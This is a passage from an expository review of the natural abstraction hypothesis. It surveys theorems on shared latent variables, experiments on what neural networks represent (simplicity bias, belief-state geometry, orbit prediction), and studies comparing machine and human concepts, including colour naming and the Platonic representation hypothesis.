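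For a single task, working out the hidden variables first never lowers the total, because a direct solution needs only the products relevant to that task, while the full set of hidden variables may require others. With many tasks, the learner can reuse the hidden variables. Suppose there are ten, and having them lowers the degree of each task by two. Calculating all ten adds at most 10² = 100 to the total, so the learner should calculate them if it has more than 50 such tasks.

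A learner can have a reason to learn a shared representation and still learn the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues show that such a learner recovers the hidden variables if its tasks also tend to be low-degree functions of them. They find that recovery depends on the network's architecture too.

Of these results, this one comes closest to proving that simplicity leads to particular variables, but its assumptions are strong. The observations must contain everything about the hidden variables, which rules out a learner that observes a gas only through a thermometer. Every combination of hidden bits must be possible. The learner must also reach the lowest total degree, which a real network might not do.

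Degree is also a different measure of simplicity from description length. The parity of 100 bits has degree 100, the highest possible, but a very short program computes it. A network with a low-degree bias would therefore avoid parity, while Solomonoff induction would learn it easily. And the theorem concerns the variables that generated the data, which may not be high-level. In the ring of 1,000 cells without noise, the generating variables are the cells of the first row, not the gliders.

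### Criticisms and corrections

Natural latents and condensation both assume that the learners have divided the world into the same observations. Lang, Jenner and Chan illustrate the problem with this assumption using two particles that are always on the same side of some point. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. A physicist might instead record the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them. This description contains the same information as the two positions, but the distance doesn't reveal the side, so the redundancy is gone.

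Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, because things directly affect only what is near them. No evolved creature would have senses that mixed together five distant patches of space. This reply addresses arbitrary mixtures, which a simplicity-seeking learner would also tend to avoid. But Lang and Jenner's side pointed out that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable and can be described about as briefly as the two positions.

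Some everyday concepts fail the test under any division of this kind. For example, no one can tell that there are three things on a floor by examining only one of them. Comparing many different groups of three would require someone to have already sorted the groups by number.

Lang, Jenner and Chan also objected that information theory doesn't account for how a learner stores a variable. Suppose Bob's model contains a scrambled copy of Alice's variable, produced by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Bob's copy determines Alice's variable, so the theorem's conclusion holds, yet no one could translate the copy back into her variable. The Kolmogorov complexity version has the same gap, because a short program can take longer than the age of the universe to run. Wentworth agreed and said that representation had become his main line of work.

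For a related reason, the theorem does not show that an ideal learner ever calculates a natural latent or uses it to predict. In the noisy ring of 1,000 cells, the learner stores the first row and the flips, which determine the whole history. Any natural latent between two parts of that history is therefore a function of what the learner stores, but so is every other fact about the ring.

Wentworth and Lorell give reasons why some learners would find the same variables. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observed variables, so a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel would tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that can't rely on any one input would tend to keep track of it. They present these as intuitions, and neither follows from a preference for short descriptions alone. A learner with limited memory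 seems most likely to fit the first description.

In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Nate Soares, who had tried to develop a similar theory, objected to Wentworth's earlier results. One applied only to infinitely many variables, and Soares pointed out that a real category, such as windows, has only finitely many members. Wentworth acknowledged that he had underestimated the difficulty of extending the results to finite cases. The 2025 theorem about natural latents answers this objection because it needs only two observations and gives an explicit bound on the error.

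Another complaint concerned the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Roughly, it says that if a few numbers can summarise everything a large sample reveals about some unknown quantities, the data must follow a distribution from a convenient class that includes the bell curve. Wentworth had extended it to networks of variables with few connections. Soares replied that the theorem assumes a small summary exists, so it doesn't solve the puzzle of why small summaries are so common. Wentworth called this a big gap. He had also hoped to prove that the detail left out by natural abstractions always follows a distribution from the convenient class. His proof was wrong, and he told Lang, Jenner and Chan that he thought the statement was 80% likely to be false.

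Soares still expects that any mind that predicts a gas far ahead without simulating it exactly will have to use energy as a variable. But he expects that if the definition of a natural abstraction is loose enough to include windows, it will also include a great many other variables, and a mind's design, training and goals will determine which ones it uses.

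## What do neural networks learn from processes we already understand?

Researchers can test how much a learner's design and training determine the variables it uses. They train a neural network on data from a process they wrote themselves, then compare what they find inside the network with the variables that produced the data. The results apply to simplicity-seeking learners only to the extent that neural networks seek simplicity, which is not obvious because ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors and does not count the bits needed to describe those weights.

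### A built-in preference for simple functions

Networks often have more weights than training examples, so they could fit those examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would give useless answers to new examples. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether a preference for simple functions explains why networks usually avoid the useless fits. They studied functions that take seven bits and answer yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. Their complexity measure, Lempel–Ziv, works like zip compression and gives a low value to a string that mostly repeats earlier pieces of itself.

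Researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly as 2^−K, much like the weights in Solomonoff induction. Since about 2^K functions have complexity K, the two factors cancel, and an untrained network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the preference for simplicity were slightly weaker, with the probability falling as 2^−0.8K, functions with complexity 120 would together be 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as functions with complexity 20.

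Mingard and colleagues could weaken the networks' preference for simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. Some 2^64 functions fit the training answers, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. Networks with the strong preference did well on simple targets. Networks with the weakest preference did much worse, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function before training. Both did badly on very complex targets.

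The preference for simple functions comes largely from the network's design and initial weights. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the share of untrained networks at that level by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training examples. The product closely predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse when their initial weights were drawn from a wider distribution. In large models, training probably adds other preferences.

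Networks are biased toward simple functions, but a function can have a short program without being simple in this sense. For example, a short program can generate the binary digits of π, but a zip program can't compress them. The 2^−K rule also sets only an upper limit on a function's probability, which keeps complex functions improbable but allows a function with a short program to be improbable too.

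The preference for simplicity can also lead a network to the wrong function. In networks where the preference was strong, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the true one. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, "green background" may be a simpler rule than "cow", and nothing in the photographs rules it out.

None of these experiments bears directly on the three tests, because they concern which answers a network gives and not how it computes them.

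### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process has an unseen state that changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching partway through doesn't know which step comes next, so they can only assign a probability to each possibility. This list of probabilities is their **belief state**.

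Each new symbol x changes the belief state η to

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the table T^(x) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing x. If the first symbol is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the observer assigns a probability of 2/3 to the next step being random.

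| Symbols seen | Belief that the next step is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last two rows give the same forecast for the next symbol but very different ones for the symbol after it. A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next symbol would therefore do worse on the one after. The belief states that keep recurring correspond to the causal states of computational mechanics.

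Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The possible belief states form a fractal. The transformer passes 64 numbers from layer to layer, called the residual stream. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best matched the correct belief for each sequence, and these sums reproduced the fractal.

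Several checks tested whether the regression on 64 numbers had produced the fractal by accident. The fractal appeared gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. Shuffling which belief went with which sequence made the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Regression recovered these states from all the layers together but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true ones with an R² (the share of variation a fit accounts for) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for the next-symbol forecasts alone. The network was trained only to predict the next symbol, but it had kept distinctions that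 matter only for later ones.

These results help test whether a learner recovers high-level variables, and the networks pass if the standard is that a short, simple calculation can read those variables from the network. The calculation did not have to be this simple, since Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without storing the beliefs in a linear form. But the hidden states are the process's own states, with no finer detail beneath them, so recovering them is more like recovering a cellular automaton's rule than noticing its gliders.

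### More compact than a list of hidden states

The variables in the triangle are easy to interpret because exactly one hidden state holds at a time. Some processes can't be described this way with finitely many states. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) includes two examples. A single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate the first, a source of four symbols called the Bloch Walk. Its belief states lie in a disc instead of a triangle. The disc has no corners, and every point on its edge represents as much certainty as the model allows. The second, the Moon process, can't be generated with any finite quantum memory, but a more general model with three dimensions can generate it.

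The trained networks were ordinary software and used no quantum physics. A point in a disc is two coordinates, which any network can store. Riechers and colleagues found the disc in transformers and in three kinds of recurrent network, which read symbols one at a time. They compared the theoretical similarity of each pair of belief states with the similarity decoded from a transformer and one kind of recurrent network. The two agreed with an R² of at least 0.99 for the compact models, but at most 0.56 for an ordinary model of the Bloch Walk that remembers only the last three symbols.

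This is good evidence that differently built networks can converge on the same variables when they learn from the same data. It gives less reason to think that people would recognise those variables. A person would probably describe such a source by listing the states it might be in, but no finite list is exact here. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri called models of this general kind opaque for a similar reason. However, the comparison covers only one ordinary approximation, so it does not rule out every more familiar description.

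### Separating the world into parts

A learner could track variables such as the gear's speed and temperature separately or as mixtures. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which happens, using five hidden processes: three copies of Mess3 and two Bloch Walks. They combined the five outputs into one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 symbols, so the data didn't mark symbol 347, say, as a combination of five outputs.

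A belief about all five processes at once needs 3^5 − 1 = 242 numbers. If the beliefs about the processes are independent, two numbers per process are enough, or ten in all. The networks had room for 120 numbers, and larger ones for 480. Accounting for 95% of the variation in a network's activity took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The dimensions for each process were also nearly at right angles to those for the others, so a change in one belief hardly affected the numbers that stored the rest.

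In the next experiment, a random symbol replaced the true one with some fixed probability, so this separation lost some information. A replaced symbol gives no information about any of the five processes, so an observer who suspects a replacement has to doubt all five readings together, and the correct beliefs are no longer independent. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When replacements were common, they later expanded to more dimensions and predicted better. When one symbol in five was random, they stayed close to the separate form despite the lost information.

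This preference supports the natural abstraction hypothesis because it gives learners a reason to settle on separate parts when the data allow it. But it does not determine the variables within each part, since any two coordinates in the same plane would work equally well. It is also a preference for few dimensions, which does not necessarily lead to the shortest program.

The number of dimensions is also relevant to treating detail as random. The networks read eight symbols at a time, so there were 432^8 possible histories, but 11 dimensions held nearly all the variation in the networks' activity. Most of the detail in each history therefore had little effect on that activity, though some may have survived in small variations that this count misses.

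### From decoding to use

A regression can find a variable in a network even if the network doesn't use it. To find out whether the network uses the variable, researchers have to change its stored value and see whether the forecasts change as they should.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the outputs of two simple simulated agents, each with a hidden state and each responding to the other's last output. Linear regression recovered the belief about each agent's state from separate parts of the network's activity, with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the stored belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The forecasts moved about 98% of the way to what the new combination of beliefs implied. Mixtures of the old and new beliefs gave forecasts in between. The replacement worked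 less well for some of the other processes they tried.

They also varied the number of agents in a ring, with each passing its output to the next as in the game of telephone.

| Agents | Numbers needed for separate beliefs | Numbers needed for one joint belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | 24 | 728 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 |

With three or more agents, the networks' activity took up almost exactly as many dimensions as separate beliefs would. (The main dimensions of variation are fewer than the totals in the table, because the beliefs don't fill all the available room evenly.)

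Of the belief-state experiments, these come closest to testing whether a learner models an embedded computation as a separate system. Each agent is a small machine with inputs, outputs and memory, and the networks kept track of each one separately. But the networks saw the agents' outputs directly, so they never had to discover which part of a larger world made up a machine. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of streams can be described as two agents responding to each other. Finding two "agents" inside a network therefore shows only that this description was compact enough to be worthwhile, not that the world contained any agents.

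Hiding part of the system made the separation harder. In another pair of agents, the exact belief state took 8 dimensions when both streams were visible, but about 22 when one agent's outputs were hidden. The networks' activity also took up more dimensions, rising from an average of 16 to 27. A coarser view of a system can require a more complicated model of it, as with the merged three-state system whose labels had infinitely many causal states.

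A transformer reads all earlier symbols at once, so it can't simply apply the update formula one symbol at a time. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found evidence that it performs a partial update in parallel. By adding this restriction to the equations for ideal prediction, they could predict in detail which earlier symbols the transformer's attention heads (the parts that carry information between positions) would draw on.

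Large language models also seem to form belief states while reading a prompt. The effect of editing a belief is hard to interpret because the belief also determines the forecast for the next symbol, so an edit might work only by changing a stored forecast. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this by moving the belief in a direction that leaves the next forecast unchanged, like moving between the last two rows of the table of beliefs above. These edits still had a distinctive effect on the model's later layers. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models store beliefs about two parameters, μ and σ (the usual symbols for a mean and a spread), on curved surfaces. Edits along a straight line could leave the surface and change things the researchers meant to keep fixed, which happened less when edits followed the curve. A linear regression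 that locates a variable may therefore be a poor guide to changing it.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a harder case because people have described it in more than one way. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that falls with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999.

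Vafa and colleagues looked for forces in the network by giving it a little training on a new task and watching how it generalised. A physicist who sees a few examples of forces will guess the rest with Newton's law, and a network that represents orbits in Newton's terms should tend to generalise in the same way. The team chose this test over regression on the network's activity, arguing that regression can't show which variable the network uses if several can be decoded.

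After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass and left out distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

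The comparison is slightly uneven because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly. The positions contain very little information about the masses, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. This difference can't explain the whole failure, because a planet's mass stays the same along its orbit and the predicted force should still have varied with distance.

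The same method gave a similar result for the board game Othello. The trained networks' top predicted move was legal about 90% of the time. But a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 out of 1 on a measure of whether a network treats two game records alike when they lead to the same board, and an untrained one scored 0.71. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong but the set of legal next moves exactly right. In effect, it discarded too much, treating as noise any details of the board that didn't affect which moves were legal next.

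This seems to conflict with the result from the three-bit process, where the network kept distinctions it did not need for its next forecast, but the methods measure different things. Shai, Marzen and colleagues decoded what was present in the network, while Vafa and colleagues measured what carried over to a new task. A variable could be present and still have little influence on how the network learns something else.

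### Which built-in assumptions lead to forces?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain and fix the failure on orbits. They traced the first problem to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin had its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring bins are no more related than any other two, so the network has to learn from the data that those bins are close together. In the trained network, the best linear readout of a bin's position had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurry cloud.

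The bins are also too coarse for calculating forces from recent positions. Together they span 100 astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the sun is one), and each is about 0.0143 units wide. A straight line through the Earth's last two weekly positions would miss the next one by about 0.0145 units, so the effect of the sun's pull over that time is only about as large as one bin. A network that calculated forces this way would get mostly rounding error, while one that fitted a curve to a long history could average the error away.

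Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the actual coordinates. Small errors built up as the networks predicted further ahead, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the networks much more robust, and they predicted orbits better than networks that used bins. But a network represented forces precisely only when Liu and colleagues limited how many past positions it could use.

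| Positions the network can see | R² for decoding the force | R² for decoding the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only two positions has to predict the next one from the planet's position and velocity, as one would using Newton's law. A network given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position along it. Using 100 positions also gave more accurate predictions, because it reduces the effect of noise. If each coordinate is off by 0.1 and the positions are 0.2 time units apart, a velocity calculated from two positions will be off by about 0.7 in each direction, while a planet at distance 1 moves at a speed of about 1. Training a network only for accuracy therefore favors ellipses.

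Both descriptions of these orbits are equally correct. Two successive positions determine the ellipse, given the strength of the sun's pull. The ellipse, the current position and the direction of travel determine the velocity. As with the gear, two learners can predict equally well from different variables, and here a limit on memory determined which variables they used. In this case people would recognise both sets of variables.

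The evidence is weaker than it seems from the figures. All the planets in this simplified world orbit the same sun, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. That may be why the force could be decoded even from the network with a long context, with an R² of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues relied on linear decoding and did not repeat the test of generalising to a new task. They therefore have not shown that their networks would apply Newton's law where Vafa's network failed to.

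Some data are not enough for any method to recover the law behind them. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) considers an object that moves in a perfect circle. Gravity could hold it there, but so could a spring whose pull grows with distance, and a perfect recording of any length fits both. A learner could only choose between them by a preference of its own, such as for the law that is shorter in its language. Starting the object at rest at twice the radius would help distinguish the laws, because the spring's initial pull there is eight times as strong as gravity's. A short while later the two predicted distances differ by 0.138, so with measurement noise of 0.1, one trial identifies the law about 75% of the time and ten trials about 98%.

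That ambiguity does not explain the failure of the network trained on millions of solar systems. Its data included orbits of many sizes, which rule out a spring-like force because all orbits under such a force would take the same time. But the spring example shows what a learner can miss when it only observes. People found their physical variables partly by dropping, pushing and heating things, while most networks learn only from observations.

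A model that predicts accurately may still have other gaps. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) compares quantities that simulators learned with the system's true energy, and treats forecast accuracy and energy conservation as separate questions. It also cautions against mistaking the recovery of a known formula for discovery. An equation-finding program could recover the energy formula when researchers gave it the known energy as the target and a list of terms that included the right ones, but the paper treats this as a check of the program.

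The orbit experiments almost exclusively test whether a learner recovers high-level variables, because the simulations had no molecules or other fine detail to treat as random and no computer running inside them.

### Unfamiliar variables in video

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which variables to look for. Chen, Huang and colleagues had earlier tried to do without that knowledge in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021). Their program, which had no physics built in, used videos of physical systems, including elastic double pendulums and flames, to estimate how many variables each system needed and propose a set.

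*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a later version of the method. One network compresses the video frames into 64 numbers from which it can redraw them. A statistical procedure then estimates how many of those numbers can vary independently. It treats each set of 64 numbers as a point and measures how quickly a typical point's number of neighbours grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. A second network then compresses the 64 numbers down to the estimated count.

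A system determines how many variables are needed to describe it, but not which ones. A swinging pendulum needs two, which a physicist would call its angle and angular velocity. A network could redraw a video of the pendulum equally well using any other two variables from which those can be calculated.

Later work tries to narrow the choice of variables. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* looks for variables that change smoothly over time. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) explicitly aims for variables that people can interpret. It uses pairs of successive frames because a single frame doesn't show velocity. It assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one setting of the variables and that the variables change without randomness. Under those assumptions, nothing is left to treat as noise, so the method can pass the test of finding a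 few variables among many pixels but doesn't address the test of treating detail as random.

A smoothness criterion rules out erratic combinations of the variables, but not simple ones such as sums and differences. For a pendulum, in suitable units, the angle plus the velocity and the angle minus the velocity change as smoothly as the angle and the velocity themselves.

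## Do learned concepts match human ones?

Even when several sets of variables would work equally well, a simplicity-seeking learner might settle on the human ones if people also found theirs by looking for a short description of what they saw. Psychologists and linguists have tested whether human concepts are the ones that such a search would produce.

### Short concepts are easier to learn

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, attributed the difficulty of learning a concept to the length of its description. As Chater (2000) describes the task in *The logic of human learning*, people saw pictures of "amoebas" with two-valued features, such as the shape and size of their nuclei, and had to learn which ones belonged to a species. A logical rule defined each species, and Feldman measured the rule's complexity by the total number of times features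 appear in its shortest formula.

The table shows this measure applied to objects that are large or small, dark or light, and round or square. Each rule picks out four of the eight possible objects.

| Rule | Shortest formula with "and", "or" and "not" | Mentions of features |
|---|---|---|
| Large | L | 1 |
| Large or dark, but not both | (L and not D) or (D and not L) | 4 |
| An odd number of large, dark and round | (L and ((D and R) or (not D and not R))) or (not L and ((D and not R) or (R and not D))) | 10 |

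Across 41 types of rule, people generally found concepts with longer formulas harder. The length of a formula depends on the language it is written in. A language with a word for "an odd number of" could state the third rule with three mentions. People find that rule very hard, so whatever language they think in probably lacks such a word.

Difficulty also depends on how the objects look. For adults, the rules have one order of difficulty when size, shape and shading are easy to tell apart, and a different order in all other known cases. People don't always use the shortest rule, even when its length predicts how hard the concept is to learn.

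Fass and Feldman, in *Categorization Under Complexity*, extended the test to features that vary continuously. Fourteen people played a video game in which they told enemy spaceships from allied ones by the height of a tube and the radius of a pod. The researchers divided the possible combinations of height and radius into a 4-by-4 grid. In each of 12 games, a different set of four cells formed one category and the remaining 12 formed the other.

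The researchers measured each set with a two-part code made of rectangles. The first part specifies rectangles that contain the set, and the second specifies which cells inside them belong to it. Rectangles come in ten sizes, and a 2-by-2 block fits into the grid in nine places, so specifying one block takes log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. Specifying that the set fills the block takes another 1.6 bits, for a total of 8.1. Four cells along a diagonal take 27.3 bits, because no single rectangle matches them.

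Players did worse on sets with longer descriptions, and description length accounted for 38% of the variation in their scores. It predicted single decisions much less well, with correlations between the code's best guess and the player's choice ranging from 0.05 to 0.51 across the games. Description length also depends heavily on using rectangles as the building blocks. The diagonal has a long description in rectangles, though a person can describe it in a few words.

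According to *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, most theories of concept learning assume that people store examples without summarising them. The paper's experiments are evidence against the view that people only store examples. But the experiments used artificial concepts that people learned within minutes, whereas words show which concepts people use every day.

### Colour words as an efficient code

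Languages divide colours into a small number of named groups. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tested whether these groups form an efficient code. Their main data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. They added similar data for American English.

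In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word, and a listener uses the word to guess the colour. The best vocabulary minimises

I(M;W) − β · I(Y;W)

where W is the word, M is what the speaker means and Y is the colour itself. The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, and the second is β times its accuracy. As in Still and Crutchfield's trade-off between memory and prediction, a higher β leads to finer groups. When β is 1 or less, the best vocabulary has a single word for everything.

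Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted β separately for each language and compared the language with the ideal vocabulary at that β. They tested languages left out when fitting the rest of the model. These fell short of the ideal by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.70 under a rival theory that measures complexity by the number of common colour words. The ideal vocabularies also grouped colours much as the real languages did, with an average mismatch of 0.18 (0 means identical groups), compared with 0.47 for the rival theory.

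*Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* repeated the analysis and found that languages cluster at the simple end of the range. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews similar results for container names, animal names, pronouns and grammatical tense.

### What compression leaves out

An efficient code for colours needs two things that compression doesn't supply, a measure of how alike two colours are and an estimate of how often people need to talk about each one. Zaslavsky and colleagues took the similarity measure from CIELAB, a map of colours whose distances approximate human perception, and estimated need from the naming data. The theory therefore includes facts about human perception and needs before any compression begins. The same formula would produce different colour words for a bee, which sees ultraviolet light. *Color naming reflects both perceptual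 structure and communicative need* (2018) also attributes colour naming to both influences.

*Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* describes a learner with only a few colour words that has to guess whether an object in a photograph is, say, an apple or a banana from its average colour. The best colour groupings for this task included some, but not all, of the colour classes common in human languages.

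Culture affects which colours have names. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the average speaker among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, could name only 11.7 of 23 coloured tiles. Across speakers, each tile received an average of 8.1 different names. Yet each speaker's names sorted tiles into groups, and 74% of these groups fell within one of the colour categories that recur across world languages. The Hadza thus seem to group colours along the usual boundaries, even though they lack a full set of shared colour words.

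People can also group objects by purpose, forming categories that no description of the objects would suggest. A cat, a passport and a photo album have little in common except that people would save them from a burning house.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If senses and purposes matter this much, networks with different inputs and training might form quite different concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued instead that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a single statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which here correspond to data such as pictures and captions.

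A network represents each input as a long list of numbers. The numbers mean different things in different networks, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs had similar lists within each network. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar lists in a vision network. For its caption, they found the ten other captions with the most similar lists in a language network. The score is the share of the ten pictures whose captions are among the ten captions, averaged over all 1,024 pictures. It is 1 if the two sets always match and about 0.01 if they are unrelated.

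Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or real disagreement. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more like one another.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different neural networks converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and networks prefer simple solutions. The last reason would connect convergence directly to simplicity, but the paper offers it as a hypothesis and does not isolate its effect.

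They also derived convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Certain networks learn to give similar lists to observations that often occur close together in time. In the best solution, multiplying the lists for a and b entry by entry and adding up the products gives

log [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

If a and b each occur 5% of the time and occur together 1% of the time, the logarithm is log₂(0.01/0.0025), or 2 bits. When every picture corresponds to exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, so both networks end up with the same table of similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so real data don't meet this condition.

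Even in the ideal case, the networks would share only the table of similarities. Rotating all of a network's lists together leaves that table unchanged, so the result doesn't determine which variables a network stores.

### Does the agreement survive better controls?

Such comparisons can inflate the scores of unrelated networks in two ways. Some similarity measures rise with the length of the lists. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives two 30-layer networks 900 chances to match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffled which caption went with which picture, repeated the whole comparison many times, and counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled data rarely exceeded.

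Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The trend towards agreement largely disappeared for measures that depend on all the distances at once. The correlation between one such measure and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on how near they are, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

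In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern at larger scales. For each network, they drew the shortest set of links that joins all the items, then counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap remained after the correction and generally grew with the models' ability. It fell when the links also had to have similar lengths. At the middle of three strictness settings, a 10% difference in length reduced a link's contribution to less than a thousandth of its full value.

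The size of the collection also matters. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision network, but a caption that mentions the same model of car for a language network. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured how much agreement between the networks remained in larger collections.

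| Pictures and captions to choose from | Share of ten nearest neighbours that match | Share of single nearest neighbours that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement between vision and language networks also stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of its items. The two kinds of network therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. More detailed captions narrowed the gap, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Newer language models also did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

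For the natural abstraction hypothesis, agreement that something is a car matters more than agreement about which other car is most like it. But even this broader agreement can have causes other than shared concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 on one measure, compared with 0.612. A random network can preserve similarities already present in its input, so two random networks can match without having learned anything. A high score is therefore weak evidence of shared concepts without a comparison to untrained networks.

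*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that some of the measured agreement may be spurious, and recommends studying how a system uses its representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) begins to do this. For each word or image class, it finds the direction of change in a network's activity that most increases the tendency to produce that word or class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately converted one model's directions into another's, including those for words left out of the fitting. Adding a word's rotated direction to the text input of an image generator changed the object in the picture. This is better evidence of shared concepts than overlapping neighbours, although the words and classes were human categories from the start.

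Researchers still disagree about what the results mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what networks converge to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that two models can match by one criterion but not by another, and that their training procedure and objective determine which criteria they reliably meet. Most of the evidence comes from pictures and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for networks that predict the effects of actions.

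### Comparing networks with people

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with the results of classic psychology experiments on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They sorted each model's representations into as many groups as there were human categories. The overlap with the human categories averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

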